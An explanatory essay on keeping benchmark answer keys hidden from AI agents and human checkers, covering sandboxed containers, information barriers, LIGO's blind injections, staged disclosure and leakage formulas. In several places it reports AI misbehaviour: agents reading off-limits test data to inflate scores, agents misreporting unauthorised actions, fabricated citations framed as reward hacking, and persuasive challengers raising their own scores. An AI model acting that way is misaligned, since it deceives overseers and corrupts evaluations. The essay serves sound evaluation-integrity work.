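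The bundles did include the answer key, since the judge of correctness had to check it. They also held evidence from the solvers' attempts.

The five judges were isolated but not fully independent, because all were copies of Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, which also built the benchmark. If the model has a blind spot, all five judges and the agent whose work they checked are likely to share it.

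### Reviewers that can run code

A chat model sees only the text that investigators send it, so they can hide the label by leaving it out of the prompt. An AI agent that can run code may also read any file it can access. If the labels are on the same machine, the investigators are relying on the agent not to look for them, and it could still find them by accident while searching for the study's data.

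Telling the agent to leave certain files alone isn't enough, because the investigators would have to trust that it complied and would have trouble proving to anyone else that it did. Li and colleagues list the use of off-limits test data among the ways that research agents have inflated their scores.

The labels should be stored where the agent's environment can't reach them, along with anything the agent could use to work them out, such as the clean control, the scoring program, the record of changes and results from earlier reviewers. The agent starts with only the packet and the tools it needs. When it finishes, the investigators copy its verdict out and score it elsewhere.

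Li and colleagues run their solvers in one container, an isolated software environment with fixed contents. A judge grades the answers in a second container, which holds the reference answer. The packages may contain only ordinary files, not links to material stored outside them. Results from some additional solvers go to a private directory, so the agent that builds the benchmark never receives them as feedback.

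Investigators must also decide whether to give the agent internet access. If the benchmark is public, an agent with a browser could find the labels online, however well the investigators protect their own copy. If they seeded a flaw in a study, the agent could also find the original version and compare the two. Cutting off the internet prevents both, but makes the test less realistic if reviewers would normally look up related work. A compromise is to give the agent a fixed collection of papers that the investigators have checked for answers.

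### Keeping people apart

File permissions don't prevent leaks when someone who knows the labels talks to the reviewers. Suppose a human reviewer asks whether the appendix in the tuning case is complete. An investigator who knows about the flaw might reply, "Yes, everything you need is there," but just say "yes" for a sound study. That difference could unintentionally give away the label.

Some crime laboratories deal with this by appointing a case manager, who talks to the police, knows the whole case and decides what each analyst needs. The analyst might receive two fingerprints and a note about the surface, while the case manager withholds the confession. The analyst's questions also go through the case manager, who can answer them without passing on anything else.

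A benchmark team can divide the work so that one person keeps the labels and builds the packets, while another, who has never seen the labels, runs the sessions and answers questions. A case manager can still influence a reviewer by choosing what to pass on, so it helps if they work from a list of permitted fields that the team agreed on beforehand. An investigator working alone can have a program send the packets and collect the verdicts without anyone looking at individual cases.

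Dong, Li and Lin (2026), in *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation*, hid information from reviewers but kept little separation between the reviewers and themselves. They asked 12 researchers to rate proposals written by seven AI systems, including the team's own. The reviewers saw the topic and the proposals in shuffled order, but not the systems' names, scores or records of how they had worked. The reviewers were volunteers from the team's academic network, so some may have known roughly what kind of system the team was developing and might have recognised its proposals even without names. The instructions also asked reviewers not to search for a hidden paper related to some of the proposals, which only works if everyone complies.

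Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, separated reviewers further from researchers by paying 46 outside contractors to do the grading. The researchers wanted to know whether their new measure of how well a program ranks search results agreed with people more often than the standard measure did. The contractors graded documents that competing programs had ranked highly. They saw a search query, a short description of the task and the documents in random order. They did not see which program had chosen a document, any existing labels for it, or how either measure had scored it.

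A separate team recruited the contractors, checked their work and handled all contact with them. An information barrier, a rule against passing certain information between groups, separated this team from the researchers. Without this separation, researchers who wanted their measure to win could drop contractors whose grades favoured the other one, perhaps while sincerely believing those contractors were careless. The separate team could exclude people only for reasons that involved neither measure, such as failing an attention check or disagreeing too often with other contractors.

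The attention checks were off-topic documents, and a contractor failed by giving one a grade above zero. Both measures already treated these documents as irrelevant, so discarding a failed review couldn't favour either. The team excluded one person. In the 185 comparisons where exactly one of the two measures agreed with the contractors, it was the new measure 72.4% of the time, compared with about 53% expected by chance. Including the excluded person's 14 reviews changes the figure to 72.3%.

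The barrier did not cover the questions that the contractors answered, which the researchers wrote. Four of the questions deliberately echo the wording of criteria in the new measure. This overlap may make contractors more likely to agree with the measure, even if they have never heard of it. Schmidt and colleagues partly address this with a second test, which used grades that government assessors had produced years earlier under their own guidelines. Wherever those grades showed a statistically significant difference between two programs, the new measure ranked the same program higher.

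### The sealed envelope

Physicists have kept a label secret within a much larger group. LIGO is a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions between black holes. By 2010, neither LIGO nor its European partner, Virgo, had detected one. Analysts eager to make the first detection might mistake noise for a signal, while cautious ones might dismiss a real signal.

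According to LIGO's account of the test, the analysts agreed beforehand that a few selected members could secretly add fake signals to the data. There might be one, several or none. The answer went into an envelope to be opened only after the searches were complete.

On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up a strong signal that resembled one from a pair of compact objects spiralling together. Scientists nicknamed it the Big Dog. They alerted partners with telescopes, who photographed the sky over the following days in search of an afterglow, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*. The scientists knew that the signal might be fake but treated it as real. Nearly six months later, the collaboration met in California and approved a paper announcing the discovery. Management revealed that the signal was artificial only after the paper was approved,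 according to the announcement in Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!*.

The collaboration's verdict was its paper, which was final before anyone opened the envelope, so nobody could adjust the analysis to fit the answer. Benchmark investigators can similarly finalize the verdicts, scoring rules and planned analysis before they merge in the labels.

The possibility that there was no fake signal was just as important. If the analysts had known that the envelope contained exactly one, they could have searched until they found it and then stopped treating it as a possible discovery. LIGO (2017), a set of slides looking back on the episode, describes scientists torn between staying up all night to work on a possible Nobel Prize and going to bed because the signal was probably an injection. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, an official record of the fake signals, lists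 six periods of blind injections and related tests in that observing run, the last of which is the Big Dog.

A reviewer given a study with a seeded flaw is supposed to find the evidence that makes the study invalid, but the Big Dog analysts could not have been expected to tell that their signal was fake, because a good fake looks just like a real one. The test was whether they would detect the signal and analyse it properly, so calling it a gravitational wave was the right verdict on the data they had, even though the envelope recorded it as fake.

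## How can the labels be checked without influencing the people who check them?

The answer in LIGO's envelope was bound to be correct because the people who wrote it had injected the signal themselves. Investigators who seed a flaw also know for certain what they changed, but they have to judge whether the change makes the study invalid, and that judgment can be wrong. In the tuning case, the label "invalid, unequal tuning" could be wrong if the write-up showed that earlier work had already found good settings for the baseline.

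Someone other than the investigators should check the labels, and the investigators have to decide what to show that person. A checker who sees the label may go along with it, much as people who know that a patient died judge the care more harshly, so their agreement is hard to interpret. A checker who doesn't see the label may call a flawed study sound because they overlooked evidence such as the run counts, so their disagreement doesn't show that the label is wrong.

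### Relabelling and adjudication

The simplest check is independent relabelling. A second person receives the packet and the labelling rules, but not the existing label, and assigns their own label. Suppose two people each mislabel 10% of a set of valid-or-invalid cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of the cases, and only 1 in 82 of the agreed labels will be wrong.

This calculation fails if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two people who both stop reading before the appendix with the run counts will agree on the wrong label. The second person may also defer to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which annotators checked claims in research reports written by AI systems. Second annotators often deferred to the primary annotator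 when their speciality differed even slightly from the topic.

When two labels differ, investigators can ask a third person, the adjudicator, to choose one or reject both. The adjudicator needs the reasons for each label but doesn't need to know who gave it or which one is in the benchmark. In the tuning case, the adjudicator would read "the baseline had only 5 runs" and "earlier work had already tuned the baseline", then check the packet for both facts.

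Adjudication works well when one person overlooked something, but less well when the rules are vague. If nobody has decided how much tuning is fair, for example, the ruling only reflects the adjudicator's own standard. An adjudicator who sees only disputed cases will also miss every mistake that both labellers made, so investigators should include some cases on which the labellers agreed.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) made their labels partly independent of the program they were testing. The program checks whether the numbers in papers written by AI agents come from the experiments the papers describe. It certifies a number if it finds a matching value in the agent's result files and the words around that value fit the claim. To test the program, the researchers had people label each number as traceable, taken from the wrong source, not found, or not a claim.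 They kept the program's verdicts in a separate file that nobody opened during the labelling.

The program could still have influenced the labels indirectly. For each number, the annotators saw the passage from the paper and the program's three top-ranked matches from the result files. They were free to consult other files, but an annotator who relied on those three matches could miss the true source in the same cases as the program.

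A second annotator, also a co-author, relabelled 48 of the 72 claims in the final sample. This annotator couldn't see the program's verdicts or the first annotator's labels, but the first annotator was in the room. Although the first annotator didn't comment on any claim, people who know the answers can give them away without speaking, for example by looking up when someone hesitates. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the first annotator could have ruled it out by leaving the room.

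The two annotators initially agreed on 41 of the 48 claims, for a kappa of 0.75. The first annotator changed four labels after a review with an AI assistant found that they conflicted with the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the new label in all four cases, so the changes raised agreement to 45 claims and kappa to 0.89. The changes may well be correct, but 0.75 better measures how far the two agreed when they worked separately. The first annotator also relabelled 20 claims from an earlier sample without seeing the original labels, and matched only 15 of them.

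Alfaqeeh and colleagues calculated the program's precision in two ways rather than adjudicate the remaining disagreements. According to the first annotator's labels, 93% of the numbers the program certified in the final sample were traceable. On the claims where both annotators agreed, the figure was 94%. The disputed labels therefore made little difference to this result, which would have been harder to see if an adjudicator had replaced them.

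### Judging first, then seeing the answer

Staged disclosure can get an independent judgement and an informed one from the same person. The checker labels a case and records the reason before seeing the investigators' answer, so the answer can't influence either. The checker then sees the answer and records whether they accept it. If they first disagreed because of an oversight, explaining what they missed can make that clear.

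Forensic scientists developed this kind of procedure for comparing crime-scene evidence with a suspect's sample. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The US Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that the examiners had noticed some real similarities and then, influenced by Mayfield's prints, begun to "find" further features in the crime-scene print that were not there.

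In 2015, Dror, Thompson and colleagues described a remedy called linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*, building on an earlier proposal for DNA analysis. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and records what they see and how confident they are before seeing the suspect's sample. They may later revise that record, but only within limits, and they must document each change. It is called linear because the examiner reasons from the evidence to the suspect and avoids reinterpreting the evidence in light of the suspect's sample.

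One objection to a strict limit on revision is that it can preserve mistakes, because a suspect's print may draw attention to a real feature that the examiner had missed. The procedure also adds work, especially for a small laboratory that has nobody free to control what each examiner sees. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded* (2021), Dror and Kukucka acknowledged that the original procedure applied only to decisions that compare two items, and that it addressed bias without reducing the random variation in people's judgements. Their expanded version covers other forensic decisions and orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

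Ebadian and colleagues used two stages to check the labels in *Tampered ML*. A checker first saw the research context and the two experiment designs in random order, with the differences in wording highlighted, and chose the sounder design or marked the comparison unclear. The checker then learned which design was the original and what flaw the investigators had planted, and rated the item. "Valid" meant that the flaw was real and made the original clearly better. "Ambiguous" meant that the flaw might be real but the checker was not comfortable including the item. "Invalid" meant that the change was defensible or that the flaw was not real. One checker reviewed each of the 210 items:

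| First choice | Items | Then rated valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| Altered design | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 210 | 166 | 27 | 17 |

The checkers' first choices give the labels only modest support. Checkers made a choice on 196 items and picked the original in 63% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some may have picked the original by guessing or for an unrelated reason. But the low figure isn't strong evidence against the labels, because the sample deliberately included many items that the strongest models had failed, so the flaws were probably hard to spot.

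The later ratings are much more favourable, with 79% of items rated valid, but they are not blind, because by then the checker has read the investigators' explanation of the flaw and knows which design came from a published paper. The training may have added to the pressure to agree. In a practice item, a checker who picked the altered design saw "Not quite" and learned that the original was better before rating whether the flaw was fair.

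The hardest ratings to interpret are the 46 in which a checker preferred the altered design and then accepted the flaw as valid. These ratings don't show whether the explanation pointed out something the checker had missed and could now confirm, or whether the checker deferred to it. Checkers declined to endorse the other 27 of the 73 items on which they had preferred the altered design, so they did not accept everything. The 114 items with agreement at both stages are stronger evidence, though someone who has just chosen the original has little reason to reject an explanation that supports that choice.

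Investigators could measure deference by adding false reveals. They would describe a harmless change in wording as a serious flaw and count how often checkers rated the supposed flaw valid. If checkers accepted only 2% of these, most of the 46 changes of mind would probably be genuine, but a rate of 40% would make the ratings much less reassuring. A phrase in the practice item about following best practices would be suitable, because it sounds rigorous but changes nothing.

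Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the items in the benchmark are valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. The estimate is higher than the unadjusted 79% because they corrected for the overrepresentation of difficult items in the sample. Checkers rated 66% of items valid when three strong models had all failed them, compared with 93% when at least two of the models had succeeded. The interval accounts for the sample size but not for any deference by the checkers. The adjustment also assumes that the checked items are typical of others of similar difficulty, although 82 of the 210 were not in the benchmark.

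The benchmark in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) contains 615 questions based on business-school cases. An automated process turns each instructor's solution into a rubric, a checklist of points that an answer should cover, and an LLM judge uses it to grade the answers. To check the rubrics and grades for a subset of the questions, three trained annotators each wrote their own rubric and graded the answers assigned to them before they saw any automated rubric or score.

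An annotator who writes a rubric has to record what a good answer should contain, which is much harder to get right by luck than a choice between two designs. The disadvantage is that a difference in grades can have two causes. If an annotator gives an answer 60% and the LLM judge gives it 90%, they may have looked for different points, or looked for the same points and disagreed about whether the answer made them. Investigators could separate these causes by giving the annotator the automated rubric and asking for a second grade, after recording the independent grade so that the automated rubric can't influence it.

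### When errors cluster in one condition

A check that covers the whole benchmark can miss errors that are concentrated in one part of it. Suppose an LLM judge looks for false reports by AI agents under two conditions, each with 100 reports, 40 of them false. If the judge misses 10 false reports in each condition, it counts 30 in each and correctly finds no difference. If it misses 20 in one condition and none in the other, it counts 20 and 40. The judge makes 20 mistakes in both cases, but in the second case they make the conditions look different when they aren't.

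In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) looked for this problem in their own labels. They studied AI agents that took unauthorised actions and then reported on their work. An LLM judge compared each report with a log of the agent's actions and labelled it "misrepresented" if the log contradicted it, "omitted" if it left out the unauthorised action, and "candid" if it disclosed the action without any false claim. The labels did well in two overall checks. About 90% of the reports labelled "misrepresented" did misrepresent what had happened, and the judge caught 86% to 87% of all the reports that did so.

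Fayyazi and colleagues also wanted to compare conditions. One intervention was steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes, here to make its report more honest. Another was an "evidence contract", an added instruction about how to report. They therefore audited 235 labels in five separate groups. A different language model received the task, the log and the report, with the items shuffled, but not the original label or the condition. These are the results for the reports that the judge had labelled candid:

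| Group | Labelled candid | Audit disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| New episodes without steering | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| New episodes with steering | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Neutral request for a report | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Evidence contract | 30 | 3 (10%) |

According to the audit, "candid" labels in new episodes were usually wrong without steering and usually right with it. The overall checks did not show this because they pooled the conditions and measured how well the judge identified misrepresentation.

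Fayyazi and colleagues tested whether the interventions led to more false "candid" labels, which could have made steering look better than it was, and found that they led to fewer. The judge had missed many false reports from agents without steering, which made the benefit of steering look too small. After correction, the estimated reduction in false reports from steering grew from 30 to 39 percentage points. The evidence contract had increased false reports across all the episodes in which agents knew they lacked authorisation, and its estimated harm grew from 6 to 10 points.

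The audit has weaknesses too. The groups were so small that the 71% has an interval from 45% to 88%. The auditor was a single language model, and its mistakes may have varied between conditions. It could also have recognised some of the conditions, because reports written under the evidence contract had distinctive fields and steering had visibly damaged the writing in others.

In a reviewer benchmark, the groups might be types of flaw, fields of research, or the models that wrote the flawed passages. Investigators need to check a sample of labels for both unequal tuning and data leakage before saying that a reviewer is better at spotting the first than the second. A single accuracy figure for all the labels won't show whether one type of flaw has more mistaken labels.

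### Labels that can be revised

After the checks described so far, investigators can freeze the labels, but Huang and colleagues argue that in some fields the labels should stay open to challenge. Their benchmark contains 944 sentences from 20 AI-written research reports, and each label records whether the scientific literature supports the sentence. A difficult sentence can take hours to check.

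The investigators first tested how well specialists could label such sentences unaided. They recruited doctoral students who had published on the topics and let them choose the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the sentences were hidden test items whose answers the investigators had already verified, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing such a test. Most of the test items were real sentences into which the investigators had inserted an error.

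The specialists were right on 87 of the 143 hidden items (60.8%). They would have scored 84% by rejecting every item, since 120 contained inserted errors, so they must have accepted many false claims. This suggests that one careful reading by a specialist is a weak basis for a permanent answer key. It doesn't mean that 39% of specialists' ordinary labels are wrong, because the investigators designed the errors to imitate realistic mistakes that are hard to catch.

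Huang and colleagues call their alternative audit-then-score. An AI system, the challenger, first labels the claims. Where its label differs from the current one, it submits its label with evidence and reasons. An auditor compares these with the reasons for the current label and accepts the change if the challenger's case is stronger. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the challenger against it.

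The same specialists audited three challengers, each stronger than the last, without knowing how good each one was. They were told that both the systems' labels and their own contained mistakes. Accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The three audits took about a third of all the expert time, because each round left fewer claims to examine. Every claim comes with the reasons for its label, so other researchers can challenge the label.

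The results for the hidden items also show how the auditors responded to good and bad advice. These counts, which follow from the published percentages, match the totals for the first audit:

| Specialist's label before the audit | Challenger's label | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

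The specialists accepted 80% of the corrections they needed and gave up a correct label in 17% of the cases where they were right and the challenger was wrong, so they were clearly using some judgement. But when the specialists and the challenger both started out wrong, the audit corrected nothing, and those 16 claims account for more than half of the 28 remaining errors.

At these rates, a system can raise its own score by being persuasive. Take the earlier example of a reviewer that agrees with 80 of 100 labels, where 5 of the 20 disputed labels are wrong. If the other 80 labels are right, the reviewer's true accuracy is 85%. An auditor who accepts 80% of its correct challenges and 17% of its mistaken ones will fix 4 labels and make 2 or 3 correct ones wrong. The number of wrong labels falls from 5 to about 3.6, but the reviewer's score rises to between 86% and 87%, which is above its true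 accuracy. If the reviewer argued well enough to win half of its mistaken challenges, it would score about 91%, and the answer key would have more errors than before the audit. This can happen unintentionally if the reviewer writes convincing reasons for its mistakes.

The comparison of systems in *DeepFact* has a related weakness, because two of the three challengers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the investigators' own system. One of those versions later scored 83.4% against the revised labels, compared with 69.1% for the best rival, GPT-Researcher. But GPT-Researcher never had a chance to challenge a label, so a wrong label that counted against it was more likely to survive. Huang and colleagues held no further rounds because no rival beat their system on the hidden items. Challengers can't change the verified answers to those items, so DeepFact-Eval is probably the better system, but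 the size of its lead is less certain.

DeepFact-Eval was also tested on benchmarks made by other researchers, and the labels it disagreed with were then re-examined. On SciFact, this raised its estimated accuracy by about 10 points, to 94.7%, and on Factcheck-Bench it added 11 points, for a total of 93.0%. This is discrepant analysis again, and because only the disagreements were re-examined, both figures could only go up.

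Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates could fit the labels to the challengers' style of reasoning or search habits. They plan to use AI systems for most future audits, to open an audit only when a challenger does better than the current labels on the hidden items, and to bring back human experts once changes exceed 5% of the labels, which for 944 claims means at the 48th change. They also tried accepting a change only when both a human and an AI auditor approved it. Accuracy on the hidden items rose from about 86% to 88% in the second round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, so the stricter rule seems to have blocked good changes as well as bad ones.

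The hidden items are the main protection against drift, so their answers need to be right. About a month after the audits, the specialists saw these items with their answers and an explanation of how the investigators had made them. They confirmed 99.3% of the answers, although they had got only 60.8% right when working alone. An inserted error is much easier to confirm than to find, so the answers may well be correct. But this check has the same limitation as the second stage of *Tampered ML*, because a specialist who deferred to the investigators would also have confirmed the answers.

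Investigators who allow challenges can reduce the reward for persuasion by publishing each system's score before and after its own challenges. They can hide from the auditor which set of reasons belongs to the challenger, so that the auditor favors neither the current label nor the new system. They can also mix randomly chosen undisputed labels in with the disputed ones, so that an audit can lower the system's score as well as raise it.

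## How much does the separation protect a score, and what does it leave unprotected?

A leak matters more in some benchmarks than in others, and a simple formula gives a sense of how much. Suppose a reviewer would judge a share *a* of the cases correctly without help, and a share λ of the packets reveal the label to it. If it copies the label whenever it finds one, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − λ)*a* + λ

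A reviewer with a true accuracy of 60% that finds the label in a quarter of the packets scores 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25, or 70%. If it finds the label in half of them, it scores 80% and ranks above a better reviewer that gets 75% of cases right and never notices the labels. This could happen even if both received identical packets, with the labels in file properties that only one of them reads.

If both reviewers use the same leak, their ranking stays the same but the gap between their scores narrows. If a quarter of the packets contain the labels, true accuracies of 60% and 75% become scores of 70% and 81%. The weaker reviewer gains more because it would have got more of the leaked cases wrong.

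The formula assumes that the leaking cases are as hard as the rest. A leak only helps with cases the reviewer would otherwise have got wrong. If our 60% reviewer would have got 90% of the leaking quarter right anyway, its score rises only to 62.5%, but if it would have got 20% right, its score rises to 80%. The larger rise is quite plausible with seeded flaws, since the subtler ones may take more editing and leave more traces.

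A weaker clue has a smaller effect and can lower a reviewer's score. Suppose a quarter of the packets contain a clue that is right 68% of the time, like length in the earlier example. If reviewers follow the clue whenever it appears, one with 60% accuracy rises to 62%, while one with 75% accuracy drops to about 73%.

Investigators who knew λ could calculate the true accuracy from the score. They rarely know λ, because it depends on what the reviewer noticed as well as on what the packets contained. Removing the leaking packets and scoring the rest is safer.

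### When the labels follow the reviewer

The same formula applies when the people making the labels can see the reviewer's verdicts. Suppose they adopt those verdicts as labels in a quarter of the cases. The reviewer matches all of those labels, so if the other labels are correct, its 60% accuracy again becomes a score of 70%, even though it never saw a label.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions, using a fixed list of 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw tags suggested by a language model, and others worked without them.

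The researchers then scored the models against these human labels using F1, which combines the share of the right tags a model found with the share of its tags that were right, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, though neither model's answers had changed. F1 behaves only roughly like accuracy, but if we treat it as accuracy, the formula gives a λ of about 0.6.

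Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI didn't stop the suggestions from influencing them. When annotators worked alone, a majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, including in the group whose screen attributed them to AI. Agreement among the annotators also rose. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's tags when working alone and 38% when the screen highlighted those tags in advance. Investigators who take agreement as a sign of good labels would therefore have trusted the labels more when the model had influenced them.

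Some of the rise may be a real improvement, because a suggestion can point out a theme that a tired annotator missed. The task is too subjective for the experiment to show how much. Specialists labelling something more definite, like unequal tuning, might also be harder to sway than crowdworkers.

Medical researchers already treat blinding as a concern in both directions. Under the orthopaedics guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a study should report whether the people interpreting the reference standard were blinded to the AI's output. If it compares human readers with the AI, it should also report whether those readers were blinded to both the AI's results and the reference standard.

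Annotators who can't see the model's output can miss examples that it would have helped them find. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts for clues about their writers, a language model found several examples that the annotators had overlooked. The project used staged disclosure, showing the model's output last, so it could use these examples and still keep a set of independent human labels. A benchmark should score the model that made the suggestions against the independent set.

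### Wrong labels

A label can be perfectly hidden and still be wrong. Suppose a share *e* of the valid-or-invalid labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the reviewer's own. The reviewer matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a reviewer is 90% accurate and 10% of the labels are wrong, the two agree on 82% of items: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 90%. Label errors also multiply the differences between reviewers by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, so a true gap of 10 points becomes 8. Label errors unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes don't change the expected ranking, unlike a leak that only one reviewer uses, but chance can more easily reverse the smaller gap.

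The reviewer's errors may well be related to the errors in the labels. If the reviewer and the labels are each wrong on 10 of 100 cases, the reviewer can score anywhere from 80%, if none of the mistakes overlap, to 100%, if the mistakes are identical. A score near the top of that range is more likely if a language model made the labels and a similar model is under test. Hiding the labels doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer can make the same mistakes as the labeller without seeing the labels.

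A score higher than a perfect reviewer should get is a warning sign for investigators. If a careful check suggests that 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reviewer should score about 90%. A reviewer that scores 97% may have seen some of the labels or share some of the labeller's mistakes, although the 10% estimate could also be off.

### Answers learned before the test

If a model remembers a share λ of the labels from training, the leakage formula describes the effect, but cleaning up the packets won't remove it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one. Another kind, which it calls acquired contamination, is specific to a particular run of the test, so nobody can rule it out when releasing the benchmark. The categories still need work, since two outside coders who applied them using a written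 manual reached a median agreement of only 0.21 on a kappa-like scale.

*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends keeping a random share of the cases private when building a benchmark. Because the split is random, the public and private cases should be equally difficult, so a model that later does much better on the public ones has probably benefited from their publication. Without such a reserve, investigators have to write new cases years later and argue that they are just as hard.

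The reserve needs to be fairly large. If a model gets 80 of 100 public cases right and 70 of 100 reserved ones, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for this kind of audit, has the same limit because its precision depends on the size of its private set. It also warns that a gap can show that a public score is fragile without showing why. Comparing a model's answers to original and reworded cases has the further weakness of missing any contamination that survives the rewording.

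### The mix of cases

Most benchmarks contain a far higher share of flawed cases than a reviewer would meet in ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed studies and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. In a benchmark of 100 studies, half of them flawed, it raises 40 correct objections and 5 false alarms, so 89% of its objections are right. At the same rates, it raises 40 correct objections and 95 false alarms among 1,000 ordinary submissions of which 50 are flawed, so only 30% of its objections are right.

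In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked language models 900 questions and checked whether the works they cited exist. A program looked up each citation in databases, and an LLM judge with web access checked those the program couldn't confirm. To test this system, Naboulsi labelled 50 citations by hand without seeing the system's verdicts. The system matched 96% of the labels, above the 90% threshold set in advance, while the program alone matched 46%.

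But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. The system did better than this judge on four citations and worse on none. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and all four would favor the same one 12.5% of the time. So although the check was blind, it gave little evidence that the system could tell a fake citation from a real one.

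Naboulsi therefore ran a second check on 150 citations, chosen to include more fakes. This time the labelling form contained none of the evidence that the system had gathered, in case it influenced the labels. These were the results:

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 50 | 150 |
| Fakes, by hand label | 6 | 73 |
| System's accuracy | 96.0% | 71.9% (weighted) |
| Accuracy of always answering "real" | 88.0% | 54.6% (weighted) |
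| Only the system right / only "real" right | 4 / 0 | 57 / 21 |

The second result is much stronger evidence despite the lower accuracy. The system caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations it called fake were fake. The second set came from different models, had a different mix, and followed a stricter procedure, so the drop in accuracy from 96% to 72% doesn't mean the system got worse. The comparison with a trivial answer serves the same purpose as Chen and colleagues' validation power. However, Naboulsi made all the labels alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would agree.

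Sampling each type of verdict separately also exposed a fault that a single accuracy figure could have hidden. The judge had never checked citations that the program confirmed as real, and only 12 of the 20 sampled were labelled correctly. Naboulsi had the judge review 6,852 such citations. After this correction, the estimated increase in fabrication from asking a model for citations, rather than just a longer answer, rose from 12.6 to 28.4 percentage points.

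The judge also changed during the study. It called 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material was almost the same. It had been searching less, but the share stayed at 50% after its searching recovered. A scorer that relies on live web searches can still drift when the label file is frozen. If investigators score one reviewer's answers in the first week and another's in the third, this drift could look like a difference in skill. They should therefore score the answers in mixed order.

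Seeded flaws may not resemble the ones researchers make by accident. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of altered numbers and 30% of missing controls. On a benchmark where 80% of the flaws are altered numbers and the rest are missing controls, it catches 78% of all flaws. If only 20% of natural flaws are of the first kind, it would catch 42% in real use. Altered numbers are easy to plant, so a benchmark can unintentionally end up with too many of them.

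Collecting natural flaws avoids this but makes the labels less certain. Naboulsi argues that investigators can't plant fake citations as they plant other faults, because any model asked for sources can invent one, and only a literature search can settle whether it exists. The results of that search are sometimes wrong. A benchmark can include both kinds of flaw and report them separately, so readers can see whether the reviewer who is best at finding planted errors is also best at finding natural ones.

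### Testing a finished separation

One direct test for leaked labels is to run the benchmark twice, once with the labels shown and once with them withheld. If a reviewer scores 98% with the labels and 70% without them, the ordinary packets don't reveal every label. They may still reveal some, since a reviewer who gets 60% right without labels would also score 70% if a quarter of the packets revealed them. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may be ignoring the labels or the ordinary packets may already reveal them.

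Investigators can also ask reviewers to guess what the packet hides. Clinical researchers have long asked patients to guess which treatment they received, and often summarise the answers with Bang's blinding index. For each treatment group:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

A blinding index of 1 means that everyone in the group guessed correctly, −1 that everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 that right and wrong guesses balance. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) describes the usual cut-offs for successful blinding, 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction, as ad hoc. In one of its examples, which is close to a reviewer benchmark, cardiologists checked heart-scan readings without knowing whether an AI or a sonographer had made them, then guessed the source. The indices were 0.07 for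 the AI's readings and 0.09 for the sonographers', slightly better than chance.

The index for one group can mislead on its own. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received the sham treatment also guessed that theirs was real, for an index of −0.81. Patients in both groups mostly believed they were getting real acupuncture. An AI reviewer that guesses every packet contains a planted flaw would produce the same pattern, and its perfect record on the flawed packets would not be evidence of a leak.

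The best-known weakness of these tests is that a correct guess may have a legitimate cause. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* points out that patients questioned during or after a trial may guess correctly because the treatment worked. In a benchmark, a reviewer who notices the 5 tuning runs will naturally guess that the packet contains a seeded flaw. That guess reflects skill, but the index can't be used to distinguish it from a guess based on a leak.

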